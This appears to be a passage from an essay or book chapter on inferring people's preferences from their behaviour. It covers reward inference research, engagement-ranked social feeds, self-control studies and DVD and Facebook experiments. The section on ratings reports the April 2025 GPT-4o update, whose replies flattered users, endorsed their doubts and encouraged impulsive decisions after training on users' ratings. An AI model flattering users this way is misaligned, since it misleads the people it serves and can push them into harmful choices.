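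One of the two programs that learned planners successfully had 7,000 examples in which the researchers supplied the true reward. The other started by assuming that people plan well, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Even with this help, Shah and colleagues were not very encouraged by the results. When the simulated person planned perfectly, a program with an exact planning procedure collected 98.1% of the reward, while the neural networks collected about 87%. But the exact procedure collected less than 9% with some of the noisy versions of the simulated person, so it was not a safe alternative.

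### Small errors in the model of the person

Chan and colleagues used small artificial environments to test how much an approximate model of a person misleads a program that infers the person's reward function from behaviour. The program began with probabilities for many possible reward functions. When it treated a systematically biased person as rational apart from random mistakes, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept those probabilities.

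A person's bias could make his preferences easier to infer if the program accounted for it. Chan and colleagues describe a driver stuck behind other traffic. A driver who plans well merges in the same way whether or not he likes to go fast, so his behaviour reveals nothing about this preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if he likes speed and stays in lane if he does not. A program that models him as short-sighted can therefore infer whether he likes speed. In the first set of environments, all but one of the biases Chan and colleagues tried could make behaviour more informative than perfect planning. The program must model the correct type of bias, but they found that a rough estimate of its strength was often enough to improve on the noisily rational model.

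The first theorem in Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that small errors in the model of a person can cause large errors in the inferred reward. It applies to any environment in which actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal, and to any set of observed actions. However small a discrepancy one allows, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that, and for whom the error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible error, measured as a squared distance.

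The proof constructs this person from the data. Her behaviour matches the model almost everywhere, but the probability of exactly the actions that the observer happened to record rises steeply under some other reward. Real people are unlikely to be odd at precisely those points. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming, roughly, that as the reward for something increases, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. If chocolate becomes even better, for example, someone who already prefers it will not switch to vanilla. They can then prove that:

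average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person.

Here c measures how sharply the person's choices respond to the reward, and the error in the model is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. Halving the error in the model halves this upper limit, but the limit may still be too high to be useful. For a short-sighted person with five available actions, rewards no greater than 1 and a discount factor of 0.8 where the model assumes 0.9, Hong and colleagues' formula limits the error in the model only to 50 or less. A model with an error near 50 would treat the person's ordinary actions as practically impossible.

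Their experiments were more reassuring. In mazes, and in a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, smaller errors in the model of behaviour went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. One experiment used recordings of ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways. A program that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong location for the pad, and its estimate improved as the researchers made its model more like the players.

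That experiment used human behaviour, but the researchers still supplied the true reward, which was the position of the landing pad. They could reasonably assume that the players were trying to land on it, because that is the point of the game. Someone who watched the same people choose a career would have no known goal to check the inference against.

### Training on behaviour with known rewards

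In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the true reward, so that it learns to infer the reward directly from the behaviour, without a model of planning. Their main experiments used behaviour from a simulated robot arm. The network trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations that the simulator had labelled with the correct reward.

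In one test, the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrating arm only reached towards the right place and never touched the object. Schwarzer and colleagues then trained a new robot on the reward the network had inferred, and measured how much of the initial distance to the goal the robot covered. It scored 0.82 on average, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true reward. Robots trained by standard imitation methods scored zero or less. In other tests the arm reached for a wrong position, sometimes the mirror image of the right one. The network still inferred the reward well whenever the right position could be calculated from the wrong one. The network also came close to a perfect score on Shah and colleagues' mazes.

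A network can thus learn that a person systematically does the opposite of what she wants, which nobody could learn from her behaviour alone. It can do so because its training included the right answers for other cases. When the researchers cut that training to 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each, the score on the picking task with some of the worst demonstrations fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The network also sometimes inferred rewards that a robot could exploit in situations the training had not covered.

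The simulator supplied these labels, so nobody had to estimate them. Schwarzer and colleagues describe extending the method to estimated rewards as an open problem, and for real people it is the hardest part. Suppose designers trained such a network on the habits of a thousand people, one of whom was Quinn's radio man. They would have to decide whether to label his behaviour with a reward for turning on radios or with no reward. The network would then apply their decision to everybody who behaved like him, and its accuracy on further examples labelled the same way could not show whether they had decided correctly.

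### People who are still finding out what they like

All these methods treat the person's way of choosing as fixed, although people often choose in order to find out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They prove theorems about what an observer can learn from such a person.

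They first assume only that the average enjoyment the viewer misses by not always choosing the best kind of film shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then do nearly as well as she does by recommending whatever she watched last. But he cannot work out how much she likes the alternatives. If she watches nothing but thrillers, she may love them and dislike everything else, or she may like all films equally. Her behaviour is optimal under both reward functions, so any method of choosing between them will be badly wrong for one. If the service lost its thrillers, he would not know what to offer her.

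The observer can do better if the viewer becomes noisily rational as she learns, because she then keeps watching other kinds of film in proportions that reflect how much she likes them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if she learns fast enough and never comes close to abandoning any option. As with the biscuits, he must already know how closely her choices follow her rewards, and he must fix a zero point for those rewards.

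In these theorems, the true reward is a fixed function that the viewer gradually discovers. This assumption is natural when she is learning whether a food makes her ill, but more doubtful for films, since in the choice blindness experiments people came to prefer a face partly because they believed they had chosen it. If watching thrillers makes her like thrillers, there may be no earlier preference for the recommender to recover, and its suggestions may have helped produce the preference she ends up with.

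### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies have acted on inferences from behaviour for years, though few of them use IRL. Usually a program predicts how likely a user is to click on, reply to or share each post, and puts the posts with the highest scores first. Edelman and colleagues argue that this loses information at each step, as a person's wish for connection becomes a measure of engagement for the program, a count of daily users for the company, and quarterly revenue for its investors.

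Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured part of this loss in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they compared the posts at the top of users' ranked Twitter feeds with the latest posts from the accounts those users followed. They asked users how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. Among political posts, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected, though they slightly preferred the ranked feed overall.

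The audit compared two feeds for each person, so differences between people cannot explain the result. It shows that what people engage with differs from what they say they want, especially in politics, but it takes further argument to establish which is the better guide to their reasons. A user might click on an angry post because it provokes him, and have no good reason to read it. He might also say he doesn't want such posts because that answer sounds more reasonable, or wish to avoid political news that he has good reason to know. Milli and colleagues found that a feed ranked by stated wishes would contain less anger and hostility, but might also show people more of what they already agreed with.

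A feed can also change the behaviour that it later learns from. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned American users of X (formerly Twitter) to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved to the ranked feed became more engaged and more conservative on some questions. They also began to follow conservative activists, and moving people back to the chronological feed did not reverse the effects. Someone who saw only which accounts these users followed at the end could not tell how much of the change the feed had caused. The company therefore could not use their new interests as independent evidence that its earlier recommendations had been good. Those interests could still be worthwhile, since people can learn what matters from something a machine shows them.

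### Limits that people set for themselves

People's actions may conflict with each other as well as with what they say. In *Digital Addiction*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. They offered a randomly chosen group money to spend less time on social media, browsers and YouTube. These participants cut their use by almost an hour a day and continued to use their phones less in the weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that the earlier use was partly habit. Some participants, also chosen at random, could set daily time limits for their apps. They earned nothing for setting limits, but having the option reduced their use by an average of about 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

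Without the limits, a record of screen time would have suggested that people wanted those 22 minutes. But setting a limit is also a choice, and people made it when no video was in front of them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate from an economic model that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate relies on the assumption that people judge better when they plan tomorrow's use than when they are using the app. Most people would probably accept this about their own phone use, and their willingness to set limits is some evidence for it.

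### Ratings and flattery

Companies can ask users for ratings instead of counting clicks, but ratings given on the spot also have weaknesses. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Its replies flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI gave its own explanation in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but trials with a small number of users suggested that people liked it, and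 OpenAI went ahead.

This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it did not publish an experiment that separated the ratings from the other changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. The case still illustrates a weakness in the evidential claim. Someone who asks whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant may enjoy hearing that it is a brilliant idea and press the thumbs up. Her rating is good evidence that the answer pleased her but poor evidence that she has reason to invest, since she asked because she did not know. A rating given a year later would be better informed. The public complaints that preceded the withdrawal were also behaviour, so OpenAI did not abandon evidence from users when it decided that the ratings were misleading.

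### When behaviour is the better guide

People's stated wishes can be wrong too. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman studied customers of an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers chose their films in advance, and tended to take longer to return those they thought they ought to watch than those they simply wanted to watch. The researchers attribute this to people giving too much weight to immediate pleasure. But a customer who leaves a documentary unwatched for a month may just not be very interested in it, and a company that followed only his requests would keep sending him documentaries. The difference shrank as customers gained experience of the service, as one would expect if they were learning about themselves, but this does not show whether they learned to resist temptation or to stop ordering films out of duty.

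A better test is to give people what they say they want and see whether they keep it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. They reported being slightly happier without it. Afterwards they used it less than before and asked for somewhat less money to stay away for another month. Yet most of them went back, and many still wanted a substantial payment to leave again. It is hard to attribute their return to ignorance, since they now knew what life without Facebook was like. They may have valued things that a question about happiness doesn't measure, such as news of their friends, or they may have slipped back into a habit.

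They might also have returned because everyone else was still there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if other students stayed on it. But on average the students would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave. These answers are consistent, since a student can prefer being on TikTok to being left out while preferring most of all that nobody used it. A record of how long she spends on the app cannot reveal that last preference, because she has never been able to choose a university without TikTok.
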